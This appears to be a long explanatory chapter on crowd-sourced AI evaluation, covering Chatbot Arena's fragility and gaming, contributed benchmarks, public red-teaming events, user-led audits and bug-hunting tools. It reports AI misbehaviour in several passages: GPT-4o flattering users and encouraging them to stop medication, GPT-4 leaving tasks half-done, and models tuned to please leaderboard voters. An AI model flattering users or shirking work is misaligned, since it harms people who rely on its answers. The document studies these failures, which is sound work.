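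Training on Arena's data can improve a model's results on the site's prompts without making it more knowledgeable, so whether this is good depends on what readers take the rating to mean. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on varying shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that the first test used an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, so it doesn't show that real voters would respond as strongly. Large companies have the best chance to train this way because Arena sends them the prompts that their models answer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less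 than a third.

Meta went further with Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was one Meta had customized to appeal to voters, not the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the downloadable version to the site. Until then, anyone who chose Llama 4 for its rating was relying on votes about a different model.

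Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing 205 models to voters, although it listed only 47 as retired. Retired models are rated only on old prompts while the others are also rated on new ones, and in a simulation this changed the order of the remaining models. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found a related weakness in the Bradley-Terry rating system, which was accurate only if every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven.

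### Two votes that change the leader

A ranking can also be fragile when everyone follows the rules. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model first on Chatbot Arena. Removing about two of some 50,000 votes, or 0.003%, was enough to change the top model.

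The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings. An election won by a single vote would fail the same test, even if every voter had chosen carefully. The finding shows that the two leading models were practically tied, so a buyer had no good reason to prefer the one on top. Rankings changed most easily where the gaps were small, so the finding doesn't mean the whole ranking is unreliable.

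Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with carefully written prompts and expert graders, were harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because of the test's quality. Replacing the crowd with AI judges made no consistent difference.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has since adopted some of its critics' proposals. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), any company may test several unreleased versions, as capacity allows. If the company releases one, its score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Because luck in the first round of voting doesn't carry over to the second, companies no longer benefit from a lucky score, but they can still benefit from tuning a model to please the site's voters. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, and the LMArena software behind the ratings now adjusts for models with fewer comparisons.

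Chatbot Arena hasn't adopted the first recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which was to publish every score, including those of versions that companies withdraw. Readers therefore still can't tell how many versions a company tested to get a score.

Arena added a filter in September 2025 that removes the votes of people with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Chiang and colleagues had tested an early version on 50 users they had sorted by hand. At its stricter setting, it caught 13 of the 25 who voted meaninglessly, some of whom typed "hi" repeatedly, and wrongly flagged one of the 25 normal users. Such a filter is less likely to catch people who usually vote normally but vote dishonestly when it matters.

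Arena also no longer relies only on votes. Since June 2026 it has ranked agents partly by what happens while people work with them, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. These measures have their own problems with construct validity. The score for "steerability" originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit and making more mistakes gave a model more chances to score. Arena changed the calculation in September, after nearly four months.

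### Questions from contributors

Unlike a vote, a contributed question needs an answer key, and the contributor may get it wrong. Projects have dealt with this by having other people check each contribution. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2018) describe an early system of this kind in *Challenge AI's Mind*. They paid online workers to write sentences that a program would wrongly classify as positive, negative or neutral. One example was "30 minutes to get a cup of tea, very good job", which the program classified as positive.

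The checking worked as follows:

1. The writer submits a sentence, sees the program's verdict and says whether it is wrong.
2. At least five other workers decide whether the sentence makes sense and what its true sentiment is.
3. Hidden questions with known answers identify careless checkers, and the system rejects their judgments.
4. The majority verdict becomes the right answer.
5. The writer receives five times the usual bonus if the program really failed, and ten times if the sentence also belongs to the type requested.

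Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, made this into a continuing contest. People wrote questions that the current model got wrong, other people verified them, and developers used them to train a stronger model for the next round. The questions got harder as the models improved, so the benchmark couldn't become outdated as quickly as a fixed one. But a collection of questions that one model got wrong can't show how often that model fails in ordinary use. It may also make comparisons between models unfair, because contributors aimed the questions at one model's weaknesses.

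Keeping only questions that models get wrong also raises the share of questions with faulty answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have the wrong answer in the key. Models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly and fail 95. They also appear to fail all 50 faulty questions, because their right answers don't match the key. The faulty share therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to 34% of the 145 questions kept.

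This may have happened to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions that nearly 1,000 specialists helped to write. It accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and experts then reviewed them. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in the original set and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. The benchmark's makers reviewed a similar group of questions and estimated about 18%. The original reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes, which is little time for a question at the edge of a field. Even a specialist's answer key needs a proper check to be reliable. A shop owner who collects only the messages that an assistant "failed" should likewise reread the policy before blaming the assistant.

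### Nine people as the human standard

A benchmark's human baseline can be weak even if its questions are sound. SimpleBench, from the team behind the YouTube channel AI Explained, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, social situations and trick wording. The questions require only high-school knowledge. The team reports that people without special training score 83.7%, and for a long time the site said these people outperformed every model tested. The last model named in that sentence was Claude Fable, with 81.9%, and the team has since crossed the sentence out.

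The human baseline comes from nine participants. If we assume their scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average person's score would run from about 76% to 91%. A model that scores 81.9% could then be better or worse than the average person. The team acknowledges that the sample is small. Adding more questions wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from having tested so few people. The baseline also depends on who was tested, and people who volunteer for a reasoning test may well be better at it than most.

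### Letting anyone publish a benchmark

Newer projects invite people to write whole tests for their own communities. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organization that works on public participation in technology, presents its Weval platform in *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*. Each contribution, called a blueprint, contains prompts, a rubric for judging the answers and a procedure for validating the results. CIP gives the example of support networks for victims of domestic violence in Mexico, which need to know whether a model can provide careful counseling in Spanish. General benchmarks are unlikely to cover that, so tests written by communities could add a lot of coverage.

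Weval also combines blueprints into overall leaderboards, where the mix of contributors affects the rankings. If 40 of 50 blueprints are about law and two are about mental health, a simple average mostly measures legal answers. Someone choosing a model for a support network would learn more from the two mental health blueprints, if someone who knows the work has checked them.

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, began a similar program in January 2026. Aaron and Risdal (2026), in *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*, explain that users write tasks, group them into a benchmark and run it on leading models for free, up to a limit. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless*, report that users had created more than 10,000 tasks by June. Users can now describe a test in plain language and have an AI coding agent write it.

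This removes the need to program, but the owner still has to decide what counts as a good answer. If the description is vague, the agent has to choose the criterion, and the owner may never notice. Kaggle saves the exact outputs so others can check a result. Neither announcement reports an audit of the tasks, so the figure of 10,000 measures participation and activity, not the number of valid tests.

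Publishing the tests also has a drawback. Kang and Wang write that "if a capability can be measured, labs will race to improve it," but that race is less useful if labs raise their scores without improving the capability itself.

### Public events that look for failures

In August 2023, more than 2,200 people tested eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of challenges, such as getting a model to state false information as fact. People earned points when reviewers accepted their findings. Many participants were hackers and students, so they had more technical confidence than most chatbot users.

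Singapore's government sought different expertise for an event in late 2024, where several hundred people from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural bias in English and their own languages. In-person participants included specialists in fields such as sociology and linguistics. They could recognize stereotypes about local groups that a tester in California would probably have missed, just as the student from Pakistan noticed how an image generator depicted Pakistanis.

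The value of such an event depends on its reviewers, who have to separate model failures from reports that only look like failures. A participant might report a correct answer as false, or ask a model to write a biased sentence and then report that it did. Reviewers also need to know the culture or subject a report concerns. If they don't, they may reject the reports that a varied group was invited to provide, as happened when crowdworkers failed to understand some of the harms reported by WeAudit's users.

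The share of reports that reviewers accept is not a failure rate, because even if the models stay the same, it rises when participants are careful about what they submit and falls when reviewers are strict. Dividing accepted reports by all conversations doesn't help much, because participants were trying to cause failures and would stop or switch to another challenge once they succeeded. The organizers' list of challenges also influences what people find, as the lesson on bias did in the teenagers' workshop.

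### Which errors a crowd removes

Pooling judgments works best against mistakes that people make independently. Suppose five people check an answer, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if the question involves a popular misconception, so that each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time. Adding more people then makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a majority of 101 people will be right only about 2% of the time.

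Coverage improves in a similar way. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts on Chatbot Arena into 600 topics, more than any single tester would have thought of, and the largest made up only 1% of the prompts. The crowd still can't supply situations that nobody in it has experienced, and contributors tend to resemble each other. Ten thousand more hobbyists would add more programming questions but few of the questions that people who have never used a chatbot would ask. Organizers can improve coverage more by recruiting the missing groups, as Singapore did.

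Adding participants also gives little protection against deliberate manipulation. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that a few hundred planted votes could change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking, because only a small number of comparisons separate the leaders. Companies can gain an advantage within the rules by testing many versions of a model or training on the site's prompts.

A public leaderboard is therefore most useful to the shop owner for making a shortlist. A model 200 points behind the leader will probably write worse replies, but a ten-point gap is little reason to choose one model over another. The ratings don't show whether an assistant will refuse a refund on day 45, because the voters had never seen the shop's policy.

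## Users' claims that were later checked

Users also test AI systems without the organizers that voting sites and testing events have, usually after one of them notices something odd. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase for cases where people detect, investigate and try to understand a system's harmful behavior through their ordinary use. Someone finds a problem and tells others, the group proposes and tests explanations, and sometimes the company makes a change.

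Users have an advantage in finding problems because they use a system in ways its makers didn't foresee. One product team spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, and learned only after release that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches". But noticing a problem is easier than establishing its cause or frequency. In several well-known cases, someone with more data or access to internal records later checked users' claims.

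### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter used a machine-learning model to choose which part of a picture to show in a preview. In September 2020, the researcher Colin Madland posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. Madland swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result.

Another user, the programmer Tony Arcieri, put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a very tall image. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reports that the preview showed McConnell regardless of which politician was on top. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, but swapping the ties made no difference.

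These sensible controls made position and tie color unlikely explanations, but they covered only one pair of men. More than 76,000 people shared Arcieri's post, but the shares added no evidence about other faces.

Vinay Prabhu, then at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a broader test within hours of the dispute starting. He posted 92 pictures, each pairing a white man with a Black man, and used standardized photographs with similar lighting and expressions. According to Refinery29's *Twitter Users Call Out Racial Bias In The Platform’s Photo Preview Generator* (2020), the preview chose the white man 40 times and the Black man 52 times. This split leans against the users' claim, but a model with no preference would produce one at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

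Twitter's own test before launch had also been too small. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes 200 trials for each pair of groups, which showed no bias. If the model actually chose one group over the other 54% of the time, a test of that size would detect the difference only about one time in five.

Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They placed photographs of two celebrities, one from each of two groups, side by side and recorded which person the model would center the crop on. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. The table gives the results from Twitter's summary, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), converted from differences to shares.

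| Comparison | Crop centered on the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White and Black women | 57% |
| White and Black men | 52% |

The model did favor white faces, as users claimed, but much less than their screenshots suggested. When both people were men, it chose the white man only slightly more often than chance.

Prabhu's result doesn't contradict this, because with 92 pictures the margin of error easily includes a 52% preference for white men. Prabhu's pictures also had plain white backgrounds, while most of the celebrity photographs had dark ones. Yee and colleagues speculate that the model may respond to contrast, so that lighter skin stands out on a dark background and darker skin on a white one. When they instead scored each photograph separately before comparing them, the preference among men switched to Black men.

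The direction of the bias therefore depends partly on the photographs used, even with 10,000 trials. The one-percentage-point margin of error covers only the random pairing of photographs in this collection. The smallest group contained 213 photographs, so the trials used the same faces many times.

Users had also complained that the crops sometimes focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. In a preview of a 2019 news article, for example, the model cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men. Yee and colleagues checked 100 tall photographs of women and 100 of men, and found that the crop missed the head in at most three of each set. In those cases, it usually centered on something like the number on a sports jersey. Twitter reported finding no evidence of the bias.

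By contrast, an outside team, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, found in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* that such crops were worryingly common in full-body photographs of women in front of logo-covered backdrops. Both results may be correct, because the two teams used different kinds of pictures. The rate could be low in a general collection but high in photographs from events where guests stand in front of sponsors' logos.

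Twitter began showing standard photographs in full, and said people should decide how to crop their pictures. One reason, which held regardless of the size of the bias, was that the model always chose the single highest-scoring point. If two people in a picture scored almost equally, it would cut out the same one every time anybody shared that picture.

### The claim that GPT-4 did less work in winter

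In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. They said it left parts of a program for them to write, or gave an outline instead of doing the task. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in December. It said it had not updated the model since November 11 and had not intended the behavior.

Some users proposed that ChatGPT was writing shorter replies because it was December. Its hidden instructions include the date, and the model had learned from text by people who may do less work that month. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by sending GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through the API, with hidden instructions that gave the date as either May or December. Across 477 replies for each month, the average length was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% shorter. Lynch reported that a difference this large was very unlikely to be due to chance.

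The researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the experiment and found no statistically significant difference. But going by Lynch's figures, a repeat with 80 replies for each month would miss a real difference of this size about 43% of the time.

Lynch's result would not have confirmed the users' theory even if it was correct. It came from many repeats of a single programming task, so it was little evidence about other tasks. Length is also a poor measure of effort, because a shorter program can be complete. A 5% difference in length is too small to explain why users were getting outlines instead of finished work.

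Users' complaint that the model had become lazy was better supported than their explanation that the season was responsible. In January 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was meant to reduce "laziness", in which the model fails to complete a task. Nobody has shown that the season contributed. The November update is a simpler possible cause, but users could not test this without access to the earlier version.

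### The flattery of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it praised and agreed with almost anything. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, report that the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and supported conspiracy theories. By April 29, about a week after the complaints began, OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

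Some users had run into the problem in ordinary use, while others had tried to provoke the most absurd or alarming reply they could. The provoked replies showed only that such replies were possible. Together, the reports were persuasive because many people had found the same fault with their own prompts, whereas with the cropping model, thousands of people had shared one pair of photographs.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI confirmed the main claim and explained how it had missed the problem. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against favorable numbers. It released the update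 and later called that the wrong decision.

The favorable numbers partly measured approval, which a model can easily get through flattery. According to OpenAI, the update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The testers' doubts would have carried more weight if they had compared the old and new versions, for example by giving both the same 50 bad business plans and counting how often each praised them. An impression that something is off can't show how serious the problem is, but it is a good reason to write such a test before release. The case doesn't show that testers' impressions are usually right, because nobody has published how often similar doubts about other updates turned out to be unfounded.

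### The complaints about Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Many suspected the company of secretly weakening the models to save money. Other users saw no change, which made the complaints easy to dismiss.

Anthropic investigated and described three overlapping faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025):

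- From August 5, its system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour on August 31.
- From August 25, a faulty setting on some servers made models occasionally insert the wrong text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- A software change made at about the same time exposed a hidden bug, which sometimes made the system overlook the most probable next word.

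The claim that Claude's answers had become worse was therefore correct for some people, some of the time. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the first fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic denied lowering quality deliberately and said it never does so because of demand, time of day or server load. The faults explain the complaints without such a policy, although outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial.

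The first fault also shows why users disagreed. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too, so one person could repeatedly get bad responses while another, using the same model, noticed nothing. Repeating a message within one session would have made both more confident without resolving their disagreement.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users saw the bad answers but couldn't see which server had produced them, and few had a record of how the model had answered the same messages in July. A shop owner with saved replies from before August could have shown that something had changed, but only Anthropic could have found out why.

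### Why the famous cases mislead

In all four cases, at least part of the users' claim proved correct. These cases are weak evidence of how reliable such claims are in general, because companies and researchers rarely investigate a complaint that attracts no attention, and a false alarm usually gets only a few replies.

Suppose users make 1,000 claims about AI systems, of which 100 are correct. Correct claims are easier for other people to confirm, so investigators look into 20 of the 100 correct claims but only 18 of the 900 false ones. More than half of the investigated claims (20 of 38) would then be correct, although nine out of ten of all the claims users made were false. Nobody knows the real figures, and we can't work them out from the famous cases.

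Research on the subject has a similar bias. Shen and colleagues began with high-profile cases they already knew and searched news and social media for more, collecting 15 in total. That is a reasonable way to study how such audits work, and they don't present it as a measure of how often users are right.

The publicity a claim gets has little to do with the strength of its evidence. From about 2011, small business owners claimed that the review site Yelp hid favorable reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared their reviews before and after calls from Yelp's sales staff. But the site's filter was always hiding some reviews, so some owners would lose good ones after a call by chance, and they had more reason to post about it than owners who lost none. The claim led to many lawsuits, all of which failed, and nobody proved the bias.

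Dissatisfied guests on Booking.com gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category and found that the site calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. Any guest could repeat this test, and the result didn't depend on chance or on who was posting. A researcher later confirmed the result in a formal audit, and Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1. The case attracted little publicity.

Selection can also hide real problems. GPT-4o's flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. A fault that gives speakers of one language wrong information about benefits might do more harm to each person it affects, but few people would share it. Dai and colleagues point out that Reddit users were describing severe "spiritual delusions" linked to ChatGPT around the time of the GPT-4o complaints, and that OpenAI took no comparable public action in response. The problem was harder to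 fix than a bad update, but the researchers suspect that individual stories on Reddit were also less effective than thousands of similar posts on Twitter.

### Pooling individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose what they call aggregated individual reporting, to avoid relying on whichever complaints happen to spread. People who use a system or are affected by it report bad experiences. An administrator decides in advance what kind of pattern will lead to action, then combines the reports over time to look for patterns. Most databases of AI incidents instead collect news stories about many systems, so they can't show how any one system behaves.

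One proposal for collecting users' reports of AI problems follows the US reporting system for vaccine side effects. A single report of heart inflammation proves little, because people also get heart inflammation for other reasons. If reports about one vaccine mention it unusually often, health officials investigate. An AI system's maker, an organization that uses the system, or an outside body could run a similar scheme. The maker can fix a problem but may prefer to ignore it. An outside body can press the maker to act, but it sees only what people choose to report.

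The hardest part is deciding when complaints amount to evidence. Nobody knows how many harmed people stayed silent, so dividing reports by users doesn't give the rate of harm. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) ask the narrower question of whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the system's users.

Suppose 20% of an assistant's users write in Spanish. The administrator decides to raise an alarm if there is strong evidence that they account for more than 30% of the reports, which is 1.5 times their share of users. The reports arrive one at a time and the administrator wants to check after each one, which would make an ordinary test unreliable. One of the researchers' methods solves this with an imaginary bet:

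1. The administrator starts with $1 and bets part of it that the next report will come from a Spanish-speaking user.
2. If it does, the money grows by 35%. If it doesn't, the money shrinks by 15%.
3. The administrator raises the alarm if the money ever reaches $10.

If Spanish speakers send 30% of the reports, the bet makes no profit on average (0.3 × 35% = 0.7 × 15%). The chance of reaching $10 is then at most one in ten, however long the administrator keeps checking. If they send half of the reports, the money typically reaches $10 after about 33 reports. The actual method adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in. It also raises the threshold when the administrator tests many groups, to $200 for 20 groups.

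The alarm shows only that a group is overrepresented among the reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the administrator needs an assumption about reporting. Dai and colleagues express it as

relative risk ≥ β / b,

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, β is the overrepresentation that the test has established, and b is the most that the group's number of reports per harmful incident could exceed the average. If Spanish speakers send at most 1.25 times as many reports per incident as the average user, their risk is at least 1.5/1.25, or 1.2 times the average. If they send 1.5 times as many, the alarm is consistent with no extra harm at all. The reports themselves can't reveal which is true.

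The researchers tried the betting method on reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With an alarm set at twice a group's share of vaccinations, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The test relied partly on hindsight, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

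They also applied it to US mortgage decisions from 2019, where they knew which groups were refused unusually often despite healthy finances. No reports existed, so they simulated applicants who complained in different patterns. When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting method needed on average 638 reports to raise an alarm at 1.2 times a group's share, and more than 16,000 at 1.8 times. A faster but less rigorous method sometimes did badly when the applicants with the weakest finances complained most. In one such setting, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 5% above normal.

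A single shop would probably never collect enough reports for this, but a supplier whose assistant serves hundreds of shops might. The supplier would also need to know each group's share of all customers, as a baseline for comparing the reports.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Public posts already contain many such reports, although nobody wrote them for that purpose. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic and a language model to label them, so they could track how often each topic came up.

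Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support, and about feeling attached to it, began to increase soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. To test whether someone watching the forum at the time could have noticed the increase, the researchers ran a monitoring method that uses only the posts available up to each date and raises an alert when a topic has grown significantly. It would have raised an alert about therapy as early as October 29, 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's flattery of users became a public controversy.

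This result is promising, but it depends on someone having chosen to monitor that topic. The researchers selected the therapy topic by hand, already knowing the outcome. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at a similar time, but the researchers doubt that anyone would have thought gratitude worth monitoring. When they described the therapy topic using only posts from the first 16 weeks, the method never raised an alert.

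The number of posts also reflects what people think is worth posting, rather than what they do. An OpenAI study found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the forum's complaints about the change (406 of 1,332) involved emotional use. The share of messages is a better guide to how common such use is, while the share of complaints is a better guide to how much it matters to the people concerned.

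A rise in complaints doesn't necessarily mean that a product got worse. Among posts asking for help, the share saying that ChatGPT wasn't working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025, while the share asking for guidance or how to use it fell from 61% to 26%. The researchers attribute the change to users forming firmer expectations.

### Whom the reporters represent

Reddit's users are younger and more often male, white and educated than the general population, and few of ChatGPT's users post about it. The researchers acknowledge this. Jessica Dai, who led all three projects, returned to the problem in *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) after holding a workshop on public feedback at the University of California, Berkeley in August 2026. She argues that choosing whom to ask also determines which concerns count as important.

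Users are an obvious group to study because much of AI's effect on society comes through them. Their posts and conversations show what they do in real situations but rarely why they did it or what happened afterward. Companies hold most of this data, and outsiders can only partly reconstruct it from published conversations. Studying users also leaves out everyone else. One speaker at the workshop presented polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

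Researchers can instead recruit people and ask them specific questions, but this is less realistic than ordinary use, and the group may still not be representative. Academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which Dai notes is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and workshop participants weren't sure how that affects who takes part. Dai thinks polls can still indicate the general mood, though not to the nearest percentage point.

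Letting anyone report removes the need to recruit, but the reporters are then self-selected. The original proposal for pooled reporting acknowledges that organized groups could flood a system with complaints, as they do with online reviews, and that many people won't report because it takes too much effort or because they don't know they can. Different groups also report at different rates, and the statistical test has to assume what those rates are.

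Companies don't have to act on users' reports, even when better statistics support them. A company that runs its own reporting scheme can keep the findings to itself, and independent schemes often close when their funding ends. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching, and found that recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

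People who can't tell that anything went wrong are the least likely to report a fault. A customer who is wrongly denied a refund may complain, but one who gets a convincing false answer about consumer law may never find out. If most of the people harmed by a fault don't notice it, their group will be underrepresented in the reports, and the test won't flag the fault.

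## Which tools improve the tests people write

People can't report faults they don't notice, so somebody has to look for those faults deliberately. Several research teams have built software to help. Their trials mostly count how many failures people find in a fixed time. These counts are good evidence of how well a tool helps people show that a failure exists, but much weaker evidence of how well it helps them show how often a system fails or whether it does better than another.

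### A list of things to test

The best-known early trial dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Ribeiro and colleagues built a tool called CheckList around a table. Its rows are abilities that language software needs, such as coping with typos, negation or the order of events. Its columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a customer's name, and fails if the answer changes.
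- A directional test changes something relevant and fails if the answer moves the wrong way. For example, an earlier purchase date should never make a refund more likely.

CheckList also has templates, which are sentences with blanks that the software fills from word lists to produce hundreds of cases.

In the trial, 18 people spent two hours testing a program that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. One third had no help, one third had short descriptions of the abilities, and the rest had both the descriptions and the templates. The table gives the average for each person.

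| | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list, which anyone could print. Adding templates multiplied the cases per test by about 40 but raised the number of serious bugs found by less than one, a small difference with only six people in each group. Cases from one template are very similar, so 198 of them provide far less information than 198 separate situations. Templates probably help somewhat, because people without them sometimes tested the right ability with too little variety to expose a bug.

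Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a second person's ratings gave nearly the same totals. The larger limitation is that all 18 had taken a graduate course in language processing or had equivalent experience. They already knew that negation can cause a program to make errors, and the list served as a reminder to test for it. A non-expert might benefit more from such reminders, or might not know what to do with a heading like "coreference". A shop owner would need a list based on the shop's business, with headings such as gifts, late deliveries and lost receipts.

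### Letting a model propose the cases

A list still leaves people to write every case. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave much of that work to a language model. Their tool, AdaTest, works in a loop:

1. The tester starts with a few cases on one topic, each with the behavior they expect.
2. A language model receives several of these cases, usually seven, and writes dozens of similar ones.
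3. The software runs the new cases on the system under test and puts the likeliest failures at the top.
4. The tester reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics.
5. The kept cases go into the next request to the language model, so its suggestions move toward failures that the tester cares about.

One tester was looking for errors in a program that sorts opinions into positive and negative. The program correctly gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the tester reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the program wrongly rated 94% likely to be positive. The tester's judgment matters because some suggested tests come with a wrong expected answer, and the software would count a correct reply to one of these as a failure.

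AdaTest is one of the few such tools that researchers have tested with non-experts. Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited 24 Americans of various ages and occupations who had no background in programming, data science or machine learning. Half were progressive and half conservative. The participants tested Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that IndieLabel's users also audited, by looking for political comments that it rated as toxic but they thought were fit to post. For each political side, they spent five minutes with an interface that showed the score as they typed, then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

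Everyone used the plain interface first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as fast. In a smaller case study, a bilingual speaker with no technical background found 32 translations with the wrong gender using AdaTest and four without it. Without the tool, they tried only sentences about relatives and professions, while AdaTest led them to sentences like "The woman with the red dress is my best friend".

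Because the loop searches for failures, an owner who ran it for an afternoon might collect 50 failures from an assistant that makes one mistake per 1,000 real conversations.

The tool also couldn't supply knowledge that its users lacked. Participants wrote comments for their own political side and for the other side. Six other people judged whether they might post the comments written for their own side. They accepted comments half as often when the writer came from the other side. A shop owner has the same difficulty imagining what a desperate customer would write.

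Other trials of this method have used trained people. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) adapted the loop to image software. Its 40 participants, who had all taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field, found nearly twice as many failures when they used the loop.

### Collecting only the evidence that fits

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaTest++, a version of AdaTest that gives users more control. The researchers watched six experts in algorithmic harms at work and turned the experts' strategies into request templates that users fill in. For example, a user can ask for a test in a certain style that mentions a certain subject. AdaTest++ also has a "Not sure" label for answers that the user can't yet judge.

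Six practitioners at a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. There was no comparison group, and five of the six had professional experience with machine learning, so the study can't show whether the additions help non-experts. Its most useful finding is that three participants left out tests they needed for comparison. Two who suspected that a chatbot was poor at arithmetic didn't save the questions it got right. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons, but not for unbiased sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether just mentioning the group affected the result.

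Software that supplies whatever evidence a user requests can make one-sided testing worse, because it can produce 50 more cases for the same side in seconds. The "Not sure" label had a clearer benefit. Participants used it when they had never decided what a good answer would be, as with the question of whether iPhones are better than Android phones. As these cases accumulate, users can see that the criterion needs work.

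### A shopping assistant tested with and without help

The trial closest to the shop owner's situation, reported in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), had 71 university students look for failures in an AI shopping assistant. Most had never done this kind of adversarial testing. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. About half had the help first, so practice is much less likely to explain any improvement than in the AdaTest trial. The help consisted of one AI that suggested messages, another that pointed out possible failures in the conversation, and a third that drafted a report.

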